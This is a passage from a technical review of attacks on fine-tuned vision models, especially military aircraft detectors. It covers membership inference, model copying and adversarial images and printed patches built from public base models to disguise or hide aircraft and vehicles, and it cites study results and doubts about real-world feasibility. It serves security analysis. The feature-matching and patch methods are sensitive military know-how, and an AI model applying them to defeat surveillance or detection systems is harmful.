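Object detectors can also reveal whether an image was in their training set. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, noticed that a detector's overlapping boxes cluster more tightly around objects in training images. They drew the boxes on a blank canvas, with confident ones brighter, and trained a small network to tell from the drawing whether the detector had been trained on the image. With training and unseen images weighted equally, the network was right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 90% of the time against a badly overfitted detector that had been trained with few altered copies of its images.

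The attack needs the overlapping boxes that detectors usually discard, and its accuracy was close to guessing when the attacker's training images were very different from the target's. Hiding these boxes may not prevent such attacks, though. *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference* (2023) describes an attack that uses only a detector's response time to test whether a whole set of images was in its training data.

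### Why small fine-tuning sets are more exposed

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, explain the effect of dataset size with a simple model in which the head stores the average features of each class. If a class has S images, adding one particular image shifts the average by an amount proportional to 1/S. The average also varies with the choice of the other images, by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The shift relative to this random variation is therefore

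(1/S) / (1/√S) = 1/√S

The attacker's advantage is the share of training images correctly identified minus the share of other images wrongly flagged as training images. When the number of images per class, S, is large, this advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√S, so four times as many images per class should halve it.

Their experiments agree well with this. They trained new heads on a large ImageNet model and attacked them with LiRA. The table shows the percentage of training images the attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate for two datasets of overhead images.

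| Images per class | EuroSAT, 10 classes | RESISC45, 45 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.9 | not tested |
| 32 | 22.2 | 42.5 |
| 128 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| 256 | 10.4 | 14.6 |
| 512 | 8.0 | not tested |

On EuroSAT, the attack's advantage fell from 59.9 to 7.0 points when the model had 64 times as many training images. That is a factor of 8.6, close to the expected factor of eight. Models with more classes tended to leak more. With 32 images per class, the attack found 8.4% of RESISC45's training images when the model had two classes and 33.2% when it had 32 classes.

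A detector for many rare aircraft types has both problems, with few images per type and many types. The Dutch military vehicle set has at most 24 training images per type, which would put it in the exposed range if such images behave like these scenes. Averages also understate the risk to the most exposed images. In a test on medical images, halving the attacker's advantage on the most exposed image would take roughly 13 times as many images, compared with four times as many for the average image.

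An attacker would still get false alarms. Suppose they test 10,000 satellite images, of which 80 were in the training set. At the rates for EuroSAT with eight images per class, they would find about 49 of the 80 but also wrongly flag about 99 others. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms to about ten, but they would find only about 33 of the training images.

Membership inference also can't produce a secret photograph, because the attacker must already have an image to test whether the model trained on it. An enemy will rarely have a spy plane's photographs. Commercial satellite images are a more realistic case, since both sides can buy them. If a model trained on a particular image of a remote airfield, the model's owner has probably noticed the aircraft parked there. An enemy with a leaked photograph could also use the test to check whether it was genuine. A model fine-tuned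 on classified images can therefore be sensitive even if its base model is public.

### Copying the model through repeated queries

In model extraction, the attacker sends many images to a model and trains a copy on its outputs. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attackers who have images similar to the training data from those who have none and must generate their own, using the target model's outputs to refine them.

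Transfer learning makes a model easier to copy because the attacker can start from the same base model and only has to learn what fine-tuning added. Chen and colleagues tested this on four classifiers of ordinary photographs. With at least 10,000 queries, copies started from the right base were more accurate and agreed with the target more often than those started from a wrong base or random weights. The attacker needed no labelled images, because the target's outputs served as labels.

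Detectors are harder to copy than classifiers because the attacker has to reproduce boxes as well as labels. *MEAOD* (Li, Shi et al., 2023) nevertheless reports an "extraction performance" of over 70% with 10,000 queries. To copy an aircraft detector this way, an attacker would also need thousands of suitable overhead images, including some of rare aircraft types.

### Closed systems and captured equipment

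Outsiders cannot submit images to a detector on a closed military network or read its results. Model extraction is therefore unrealistic, because watching how a drone reacts would provide only a few uncertain answers rather than 10,000. Membership inference is just as difficult. Fingerprinting needs fewer queries, but it relies on exact pixel patterns that a camera high above an airfield would not reproduce.

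The identity of the base model is still hard to keep secret. Contractors and military laboratories publish papers, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory has openly described radar models that start from DINOv2. An attacker can also guess, since developers tend to choose from a few popular models.

Captured equipment removes most of these obstacles. If a drone runs the detector on board and the enemy can read its memory, they have a copy of the model and don't need to extract one. They can find its origin by comparing its weights with those of public models. Frozen layers would match exactly, and even fully fine-tuned weights usually stay much closer to the base model's than to those of an unrelated network. If the software stores the class names, the enemy can also see which aircraft types the owner wanted to recognise.

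Access to the weights can also improve membership inference. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) finds that attacks tend to be stronger when the attacker can see the last layers, which developers nearly always retrain. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) improved existing attacks on image classifiers by probing the network's internal features, especially those in deeper layers.

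Still, the main benefit of capturing a drone may be unlimited access to the model's outputs. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, LiRA, which doesn't use the weights, was the best attack in most settings. The one attack that used the weights clearly beat LiRA only on a medical dataset with many images per class, and it assumed that the attacker had every training image except the one being tested. An enemy with a captured drone is unlikely to have those images, but could run LiRA. Tobaben and colleagues trained 257 models for each test, and when they trained only the head, each model took between a few minutes and an hour on an ordinary eight-core processor.

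## Deceiving a fine-tuned model through its public base model

Anyone who can download an aircraft detector's base model can use it to design images that deceive the detector, without ever querying the detector itself. The attacker alters a picture of a bomber until the base model computes nearly the same features for it as for an airliner. If the developer froze most of the copied layers, the fine-tuned model will usually mistake the bomber for an airliner too. Retraining every layer can weaken the attack, though studies disagree about how much. A model trained from random weights can also be deceived, so reuse adds only the extra success that the shared base gives the attacker.

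### Why small changes fool a network

An adversarial example usually looks the same as the original to a person. Many studies let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is about 3% of the range. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 such values. Suppose that moving one value across its whole range changes the "bomber" score by an average of 0.001. Moving every value by 3% in its most harmful direction then lowers the score by

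150,528 × 0.001 × 0.031 ≈ 4.7

A score of 3 (a 95% probability) would fall to −1.7 (about 15%). Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of its effects cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but their response to small changes is roughly linear. The attacker finds the harmful direction by computing a gradient, as in training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels.

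Networks are sensitive to so many faint patterns because training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. These fragile patterns are called non-robust features. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) found that fine-tuned classifiers inherit them from models pre-trained on ImageNet.

### Why one image can fool several networks

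Networks that learn from similar images tend to rely on similar faint patterns, so an image that fools one may fool others. An attacker can therefore design such an image using a substitute model, called a surrogate, and use it against a target they can't inspect.

Besides exploiting shared fragile patterns, altered images may fool other models because they carry traces of the target concept itself, which any model with a similar understanding of images would pick up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) suggests this explanation, having altered images using several public CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and found that these images also fooled closed commercial systems. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) is consistent with this. Among the 36 networks it tested, those trained on adversarial examples made better surrogates than ordinary ones. Such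 networks are harder to fool with faint patterns, so the attacker has to add something closer to the target object's real features.

### Matching features in the base model

In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018), the attack exploits the copied layers directly. The attacker has the base model's weights but not the fine-tuned model's weights or training images. They start with a picture x of their own bomber and a picture xₜ of an airliner. They then look for an altered bomber picture x′ that solves

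minimise ‖T(x′) − T(xₜ)‖ subject to d(x′, x) < P

T gives the features at a chosen layer of the base model, d measures the visible difference between the original and altered images of the bomber, and P is the largest difference allowed. The attacker makes the bomber's features as similar as possible to the airliner's while keeping the picture looking like the original bomber. Fingerprinting also matches features, but its images may look like noise.

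The search uses gradient descent on the pixels, with a penalty whenever the visible difference exceeds P. In the experiments, 2,000 steps took about two minutes per pair of pictures on one graphics card. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, Wang and colleagues tried five target pictures and kept the result whose features matched best.

A toy backbone with two features, f₁ and f₂, shows why the new head can't correct the mistake. Suppose a developer has trained one of two heads, each giving a positive score for "bomber" and a negative score for "airliner". Head A computes f₁ − f₂, and head B computes 2f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 2. The attacker doesn't know which head the developer used.

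| Image | f₁ | f₂ | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Airliner | 1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Altered bomber, frozen backbone | 1.1 | 2.9 | −1.8 | −1.25 |
| Altered bomber, retrained backbone | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

When the backbone is frozen, both heads classify the altered bomber as an airliner because they receive only the two features, which are almost the same as the airliner's. A head could tell the images apart only if its dividing line passed between (1.0, 3.0) and (1.1, 2.9), and training on ordinary bombers and airliners does nothing to push the line there. In the last row, retraining has changed the backbone enough that the altered image no longer produces the airliner's features, and both heads classify it correctly.

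### Success rates by number of frozen layers

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four classifiers, each built with the kind of transfer that made it most accurate. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. "Chosen label" means the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted, and "any wrong label" means it gave any incorrect label.

| Task | Layers frozen | Chosen label | Any wrong label |
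|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.4 |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1 | 37.3 |

Full fine-tuning almost prevented the attacker from choosing the label, but the model still mislabeled more than a third of the altered flower images. Any wrong label might be good enough for an enemy who wants to hide a bomber.

The four tasks also differed in their images, networks and limits on visible change, so freezing may not account for all of the variation. The iris classifier was so sensitive to noise that nearly any alteration caused an error. Tests within a single task are better evidence. In the traffic sign task, the attack worked best when it matched features at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and worse at earlier or later layers. In the face task, the attack succeeded at least 88% of the time when it matched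 features at layer 13 or later, but only about 1% of the time at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers respond to edges and lines, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the picture.

An ordinary adversarial attack on the base model fooled the fine-tuned classifiers less than 0.3% of the time. Such an attack pushes an image just across the boundary between two of the base model's classes, and the fine-tuned model's new head has different boundaries. Altering an image of a car so that the base model labels it a van would therefore probably have little effect on an aircraft detector, but altering it so that the base model extracts an airliner's features could have a large effect.

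Developers with few images may have to freeze most layers. With 50 training images per person, the face classifier was 97.7% accurate when only its last layer was retrained, but only 19.1% accurate when retraining started two layers earlier. Rare aircraft types have even fewer images, so retraining more layers, though safer, may not be workable for them. Adapters are a possible compromise because they alter the backbone's features without retraining its weights, but these results don't show how well the attack works against them.

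### Attacks that don't need a target class

*Headless Horseman* (2020) showed that an attacker can deceive a fine-tuned model without knowing its classes or having a picture of any of them. Its attack used only the feature extractor and lowered the accuracy of a classifier of small photographs by over 40%.

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* describes an attack that also requires only the public base model. According to Rezaei and Liu (2019) in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, the attack creates images that produce a very large value for one feature. Suppose the head's weight on that feature is 0.9 for "fighter" and at most 0.3 for every other class. An image that drives the feature to 50 adds 45 to the fighter score and at most 15 to any other, so the model will probably classify the image as "fighter" whatever the other features are. The attacker doesn't know in advance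 which class will score highest but can try several features. The attack is more useful for getting past a face scanner than for disguising a particular aircraft.

A third approach pushes an image's features away from their original values without steering them toward any chosen values. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested this on 352 classifiers built from 21 public backbones. They also fine-tuned the same backbones themselves to build surrogates, which gave about 20,000 surrogate-target pairs. Images made with the surrogates easily fooled classifiers with only their last layers retrained, but worked much less well when the target's developer had retrained every layer. They report that the simpler attack, which used only the backbone, worked well in both cases and was nearly as effective as attacks with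 full access to the target.

They also found that it clearly beat a standard black-box attack, but that comparison is weak because they allowed the black-box attack only 10 queries per image, and they note that such methods usually need 1,000 to 100,000. More usefully for this case, they found that knowing the backbone's weights helped at least as much as knowing everything about the fine-tuning except the weights. Keeping the aircraft images secret therefore provides little protection if the base model is public.

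### Results on current vision models

Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked classifiers that separate AI-generated images from photographs. Each classifier had a frozen public backbone and a small new head. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| What the attacker used | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
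| The whole classifier | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| The backbone and a head they trained themselves | 100 | 99 | 56 |
| The backbone alone | 50 | 51 | 28 |

The last row uses the attack from Arakelyan and colleagues, which did much worse here than in their own tests. This may be because pushing features in an arbitrary direction changes what object an image seems to show without changing whether it looks real. Training a substitute head gave the attacker a better direction, and the attack then worked almost as well as one with full access. In these tests, the substitute head and the target's head were trained on the same images. An enemy wouldn't have an air force's training set, but could collect its own pictures of aircraft.

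DINOv2 was clearly harder to fool, which matters because several recent radar models start from it. Musso and colleagues think its training makes it respond more smoothly to small changes. Even the attack with full access succeeded only 62% of the time, but it used just 14 steps, so a longer or better attack might succeed more often.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, returned to using a target picture. They trained a second network to alter any image so that its features matched the target's. The attack doesn't require knowledge of the fine-tuned model's task, and the trained network can alter new images without a separate search for each. Against frozen backbones on small photographs, it produced the target's label in 61% to 100% of cases on average, depending on the datasets. Against a CLIP model, the averages were between 89% and almost 100%.

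The attack worked even after full fine-tuning. Average success against six fully fine-tuned backbones was between 84% and 100%, compared with 1.1% for the flower classifier. Lei and colleagues say the backbones barely changed during fine-tuning, and Rezaei and Liu note that a retrained feature extractor usually stays close to the original. The tasks were also very similar, since the base models were trained on CIFAR10 and fine-tuned on STL10, two sets of small photographs that share nine of their ten classes.

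How much fine-tuning changes the features probably depends on how different the new images are. Neyshabur and colleagues found that an ImageNet model's last-layer features changed almost completely after fine-tuning on chest X-rays. Fine-tuning a vehicle model on aircraft, with both seen from above, is probably closer to the STL10 case than to the X-ray case, so a developer shouldn't assume that retraining every layer has removed the risk.

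The problem extends beyond classification. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes disruptive patches made using a public robot-control model. These patches also caused failures in versions fine-tuned for particular tasks, though fewer than patches made with full access. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, report that one attack on CLIP and similar models disrupted image captioning, object outlining and depth estimation.

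### Attacks on detectors

Detectors often share backbones too. *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, a 2019 Black Hat Asia talk by security researchers at the Chinese company Baidu, reported that most mainstream detectors reused ImageNet classifiers as their first layers. Most detectors at the time retrained at least part of the backbone, but this is no longer necessary for good results. *DINOv3* describes a detector that set a record on COCO in 2025 with a completely frozen backbone of 7 billion weights and only 100 million trained weights. A frozen backbone, the arrangement that was easiest to attack in the classifier tests, is therefore now a competitive way to build a detector.

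In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) measured how well attacks made for one detector of cars, pedestrians and other objects in road scenes work against others. They altered 1,000 images to fool a Faster R-CNN detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, then tested other detectors on them. The table gives mean average precision (mAP).

| Detector | Backbone | Original images | Altered images |
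|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (attacked directly) | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.2 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-101 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| RetinaNet | PVT, a transformer | 29.8 | 12.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin, a transformer | 31.8 | 17.0 |

The backbone mattered more than the rest of the detector. RetinaNet finds objects differently from Faster R-CNN, but with the same type of backbone it lost 92% of its score. Faster R-CNN with a Swin backbone lost 47%.

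These figures probably overstate the danger to a military detector. All the detectors had been fine-tuned on the same road images, a condition an enemy couldn't reproduce. The attack could also change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255, twice the common limit. The comparison groups backbones by design, not by starting weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a shared base model.

An attacker with a good enough method may not need the right base model, because adversarial images can also fool detectors with quite different backbones. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports success rates of 74% to 84% against three other detectors, using images designed on YOLOv8x, a large YOLO model. An older method reached 16% in the same test.

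### Compared with a model trained from scratch

Measuring the extra risk requires attacking a fine-tuned model and a model trained from random weights with the same images. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) did this with handwritten-digit classifiers in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. The attacker had a model trained on 60,000 digits from one collection, and the target had only 74 training images for learning to read digits from another. The attack could change each pixel by up to about 6% of its range.

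| How the target was built | Accuracy on the attacker's images |
|---|---|
| Trained from random weights | over 80% |
| Fine-tuned from the same third model as the attacker's | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuned from the attacker's own model | 17.5% |

The test counted only digits that each target had read correctly before the attack, so the low score doesn't come from poor accuracy on ordinary images. Reuse lowered the score by more than 60 points in the worst case. The middle row describes an enemy who fine-tunes the same public base model on its own images. That lowered the score by at least nine points here, but in another test, where the base model had learned from very different digits, sharing it gave the attacker no clear advantage.

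The two tasks had the same classes, the digits 0 to 9, whereas vehicle and aircraft recognition have different classes. This explains why ordinary adversarial examples made on the base model worked here but failed in the tests by Wang and colleagues. An attacker who wants to deceive an aircraft detector would have to match features, or fine-tune the public base model on aircraft first.

Fine-tuning helped when the attacker had full access to the target. In one test, the fine-tuned model was 85.0% accurate under attack, compared with 50.9% for the model trained from scratch. That attack used only one step, and stronger attacks might remove the advantage. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, by contrast, found that pretraining passed on weaknesses. Neither result is a good reason to expect a fine-tuned aircraft detector to resist a determined attacker.

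Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, studied larger and more recent networks. They trained 60 classifiers to spot manipulated faces, using every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet photographs or face recognition) and five fine-tuning sets. They then attacked each classifier with images designed to fool each of the others. They estimated how much sharing a backbone, type of pretraining or fine-tuning set added to the attack's success by comparing pairs that differed in one respect. The table shows these increases in percentage points.

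| Shared by attacker and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuning images | 3.2 | 19.0 |

AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, while CW-EOT looks for changes that still work after small random shifts, rotations and rescaling. Against an unseen target, AutoAttack succeeded only 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%, so increases of this size are large. A public base model gives the attacker both the backbone design and the pretraining, and neither figure alone measures the effect of having both. Also, none of the 60 classifiers started from random weights. But the results show that fine-tuning doesn't remove the weaknesses that come with pretraining, even in current networks.

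A base model better suited to the new task also seems to increase the risk of deception. Zhang and colleagues compared two base models trained on equal numbers of digit images. The one trained on digits more like those in the new task produced a more accurate fine-tuned model, but that model was easier to fool with images made using its base model. By the same reasoning, a public model trained on overhead images of vehicles could be a better starting point for an aircraft detector than one trained on street photographs, but it could also be more useful to an enemy.

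### Unknown base models and changes in image size

The attack is weaker if the enemy doesn't know the base model. Fingerprinting can identify it, but requires access to the target's outputs. Without that access, the enemy has to guess, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce the attack's success. Lei and colleagues tried their attack on backbones with the same design and training images as the attacker's, but a different training method. Average success against the other backbones was between 56% and 81%, depending on which one the attacker used, and success for individual pairs ranged from 4% to nearly 100%.

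An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by using several likely base models at once, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* did with CLIP. Mamede and colleagues estimated how often at least one surrogate in a collection would produce an image that fooled the target, excluding surrogates that shared the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images. On average, at least one succeeded for 64.5% of images. A real attacker would do worse, because they wouldn't know which altered image to use without testing them on the target.

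Resizing the image should also weaken the attack. Suppose the attacker makes one pixel brighter by 8 and its neighbour darker by 8. If the military system shrinks the image to half its width by averaging neighbouring pixels, the two changes cancel out. Systems that process satellite scenes often cut them into tiles and resize them, and an outsider may not know the exact settings.

Attackers can prepare for this by designing alterations that work at several sizes. CW-EOT does this for rescaling of up to 3%. It fooled unseen targets more often than AutoAttack, although the two attacks also differ in other ways. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 metres per pixel is a much bigger change, which shrinks an aircraft to 60% of its length in pixels. An alteration probably needs larger, more visible patterns to survive this. An enemy who can't alter the image file faces a similar problem, because they have to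 put the pattern on the aircraft itself, where its size in pixels depends on the camera and how far away the camera is.

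## Whether deception works on real objects seen from the air

Some patterns make a detector miss almost everything when they are pasted into an image file, but they have had mixed results when printed and filmed from above. In one experiment, printed patterns lowered a detector's confidence in real cars by between 25% and 80%. In another, researchers found no video frame in which their patterns worked as intended. Neither experiment involved aircraft, and an earlier study of parked aircraft changed only the image files.

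### From an image file to a real surface

An attacker has less control over a real aircraft's appearance than over an image file, where every pixel can be changed to suit that one image. With a real aircraft, the attacker can alter only its surface or the ground around it, and must choose one pattern without knowing how the next camera will see it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this difference on computer-generated vehicles, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel by class. Patterns tailored to a single image made the model miss the vehicle in all 24 test images, while one printable pattern meant for every vehicle and view succeeded in about 42% of them.

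Images taken from farther away show less detail because each pixel averages a larger area. A pattern 2 metres wide spans about 36 pixels at 5.6 centimetres per pixel, but fewer than seven in a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel. In simulated views from nearly overhead, the printable pattern's success against the same model fell steeply, from 69% at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres to 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% above 50 metres. Each figure rests on only 55 to 68 views of three vehicles.

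Viewing angle also matters, because a flat pattern seen from 60° off the vertical looks half as long. Across all altitudes, the success rate fell from 29% within 10° of overhead to zero beyond 60°. It varied less with the time of day, from 11% to 17%.

### Parked aircraft in edited images

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) proposed computed patterns as an alternative to camouflage nets, which are hard to spread over something as large as a plane. They pasted patches onto aircraft in about 850 overhead images and ran a public YOLOv2 detector on them. Covering part of an aircraft with any pattern makes it harder to detect, so they also tested patches of random noise. The table shows average precision (AP).

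| Patch | Random noise | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The small patch covered about 1% of the aircraft's bounding box. The detector's own results on the unaltered images served as the correct answers, so the starting score was 100 by definition, and aircraft the detector had already missed didn't count.

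Even in edited images, when Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large pattern to the size of the small one, its advantage over noise fell from 47 points to 24. They expected a printed pattern to work about as well as one pasted into an image, because others had used printed patterns to hide people from ground-level cameras, but they didn't test one on a real aircraft.

### Printed patterns on real cars

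Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first physical tests from the air in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. Their detector was a public YOLOv3 model trained on COCO's everyday photographs, which they had then fine-tuned on overhead images of cars. The table shows the percentage fall in the detector's confidence that a box contained an object.

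| Scene and position | Random pattern, edited images | Designed pattern, edited images | Designed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, on the roof | 29 | 71 | 66–80 |
| Street, around the car | 22 | 81 | 25–57 |
| Car park, on the roof | 51 | 88 | 25–79 |

On the street, the roof patterns worked almost as well when printed as they did in edited images. The patterns around the car were the least effective in reality, although they had been the most effective in edited images. Suppose a car has a score of 0.9 and the detector reports anything above 0.5. An 80% reduction lowers the score to 0.18, which hides the car, but a 25% reduction lowers it only to about 0.68, so the detector still reports the car.

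These conditions favoured the attacker, because Du and colleagues had full access to the detector and designed the patterns using photographs of the same street and car park. An enemy would rarely have such photographs for the next drone flight. They also printed no random patterns for comparison. In edited images of the car park, a random pattern lowered the detector's confidence by 51%, more than the printed designs did on two of the three cars there. Part of the physical effect may therefore come from simply covering the roof.

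Woo and Lee (2026) studied the same question in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, using the same type of detector, also fine-tuned from COCO. In edited images, a designed pattern on the car's roof lowered mAP from 56.2 to 6.0, and one around the car lowered it to 7.5. Random patterns lowered it only to 20.0 and 27.3. The two designed patterns also lowered the detector's confidence by 73% and 86%.

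For printed patterns, the paper gives reductions of 25% to 80%. But its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and has the same scores and frame counts as theirs, so the two papers report the same physical experiment. On the street, roof patterns gave similar reductions in edited images (73%) and real ones (66–80%), while patterns around the car gave a much larger reduction in edited images (86%) than in real ones (25–57%). Woo and Lee suggest that a pattern on the ground has to line up with the car, so small errors in placement or changes of view weaken it, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car.

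Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about patterns placed around a target. In *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, they report that such patterns had a powerful effect in real scenes, including against detectors other than the one they had designed them for, and attribute this to detectors' reliance on the surroundings. A detector that relies heavily on the background might therefore be easier to deceive without anyone touching the aircraft.

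The physical tests on cars covered sun and shade but not bad weather. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and other effects to the edited images, the pattern around the car reduced the detector's confidence by 78%, rather than 86%. The same effects lowered the detector's mAP on unaltered cars from 56.2 to 34.2, so they weakened the detector considerably more than they weakened the attack.

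### Limits set by printable colours

A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the scanned colours were on average about 46% less saturated than those requested. They then designed two patterns under identical settings, one limited to evenly spaced digital colours and the other to colours the printer could produce.

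They tested the pattern and an ordinary decal of the same size on 2,534 computer-generated views of three vehicles, against 11 models. An attack succeeded if a model that had found the vehicle no longer did. The table shows, for some of these models, how many percentage points higher the pattern's success rate was than the decal's.

| Model | Digital colours | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3, segmentation | 49.4 | 59.6 |
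| SegFormer-B0, segmentation | 10.0 | 12.7 |
| RetinaNet, detector | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| FCOS, detector | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n, detector | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Restricting the pattern to printable colours did not reliably weaken the attack. Over three runs, the printable pattern was clearly stronger against three of six standard segmentation models and clearly weaker against two of four detectors. The effect was larger when the pattern also had to avoid fine detail and resemble a plausible design. In a test of these combined limits with a smaller decal, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

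The detector results are the most relevant to finding aircraft, and they show little gain for the attacker. No pattern beat the ordinary decal by more than 2.6 points, even against RetinaNet, to which the attacker had full access. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detectors came from having a decal on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. Success rates published without a comparison to an ordinary decal may therefore be a poor measure of the pattern's own effect.

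For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match a drone's altitude. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of altitudes, the attack never succeeded. The highest true success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%

The rate in simulation was 12.1% for views from nearly overhead, so the test can't show that physical results differ from simulated ones. The formula probably understates the uncertainty, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise the upper limit to about 35%. The only success came in one of two usable pairs taken at a closer range than the simulation covered.

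### RAND's desert test

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports the most negative result. The team, mostly from the US research organisation RAND, placed printed patterns on a Jeep and along its route in the California desert, and filmed it from a drone, usually at 400 feet (about 120 metres). They used four versions of a public Faster R-CNN detector, one trained only on COCO and three fine-tuned on different sets of overhead images.

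In edited images, the larger designed patterns lowered mAP from 45 to 0 for one fine-tuned version and from 71 to 2 for another. Random patches of the same size lowered the first score to 27 and left the second at 71. In the desert footage, the printed patterns failed in every frame. However, they caused false detections in close-up phone photographs, and digital patterns worked when the team pasted them into the desert images. The printed patterns therefore seem to have failed because of how they looked from the air.

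Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the cause. One pattern was 160 pixels wide, which represented 48 metres of ground in the satellite images used to design it, but the printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide. In a separate digital test, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. The patterns may have been unusually fragile, since the team designed only one of the eight to work at varying sizes, though that one did no better. Du and colleagues designed all of theirs to tolerate some variation, which could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

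### RAND's reasons for doubt

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US Department of Defense, appears to describe the same Jeep test slightly less harshly. It says the patterns disturbed the detectors at about 100 feet (30 metres), for instance by making them detect one Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above that height. Detecting the Jeep twice does not hide it, so in both accounts the patterns failed to conceal it.

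The RAND report concludes that attacks meant to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic work implies. One reason is that the target's owner can't choose the camera's angle or distance. The report estimates that fooling a distant sensor might take a pattern the size of a football field. Another reason is that ordinary camouflage and concealment are often cheaper and more effective. Also, a defender who discovers the pattern can retrain the model on it, and repainting such a large area every few days would be impractical.

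Video gives the defender many chances to detect a vehicle. If a pattern fools the detector in 99% of frames at 30 frames per second, the detector still finds the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. The report acknowledges that this assumes errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

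Keeping a model's details secret is a weaker reason to expect deception to fail. RAND tested this on a model that classified small photographs with 73% accuracy. An attacker who knew everything about the model reduced its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still reduced it to 18%. Secrecy helped, but not enough to keep the model useful under attack.

Some of the doubts apply less to parked aircraft than to a Jeep. RAND considers large patterns feasible only for targets that mostly stay put, as a parked bomber does. In a satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels, a pattern a tenth the length of a 48-metre bomber would span 16 pixels, while RAND's printed sheet would span four. A single satellite image also gives the detector only one frame. The desert test is good evidence that hiding a moving vehicle this way is difficult, but it doesn't show whether hiding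 a parked aircraft is as difficult.

### Fine-tuned public models in these tests

Most of the vehicle tests used fine-tuned public models. Du and colleagues used only such models, as did Woo and Lee. The desert test used three, along with a detector trained only on COCO. The printable-colour study used ten, along with a model that takes its class from a text prompt. Adhikari and colleagues used a public detector already trained on overhead images and didn't train it further.

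But in most of these tests the attacker had the fine-tuned weights of at least one target, so the tests don't measure the feature-matching attack, which needs only the public base model. Hartnett and colleagues came closer to that situation by testing patterns made for one detector on all four of their detectors. But the printed patterns failed even against the detectors they were made for, so we can learn little from the result about whether sharing a base model helps an attacker in the physical world.

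### What radar or a second sensor changes

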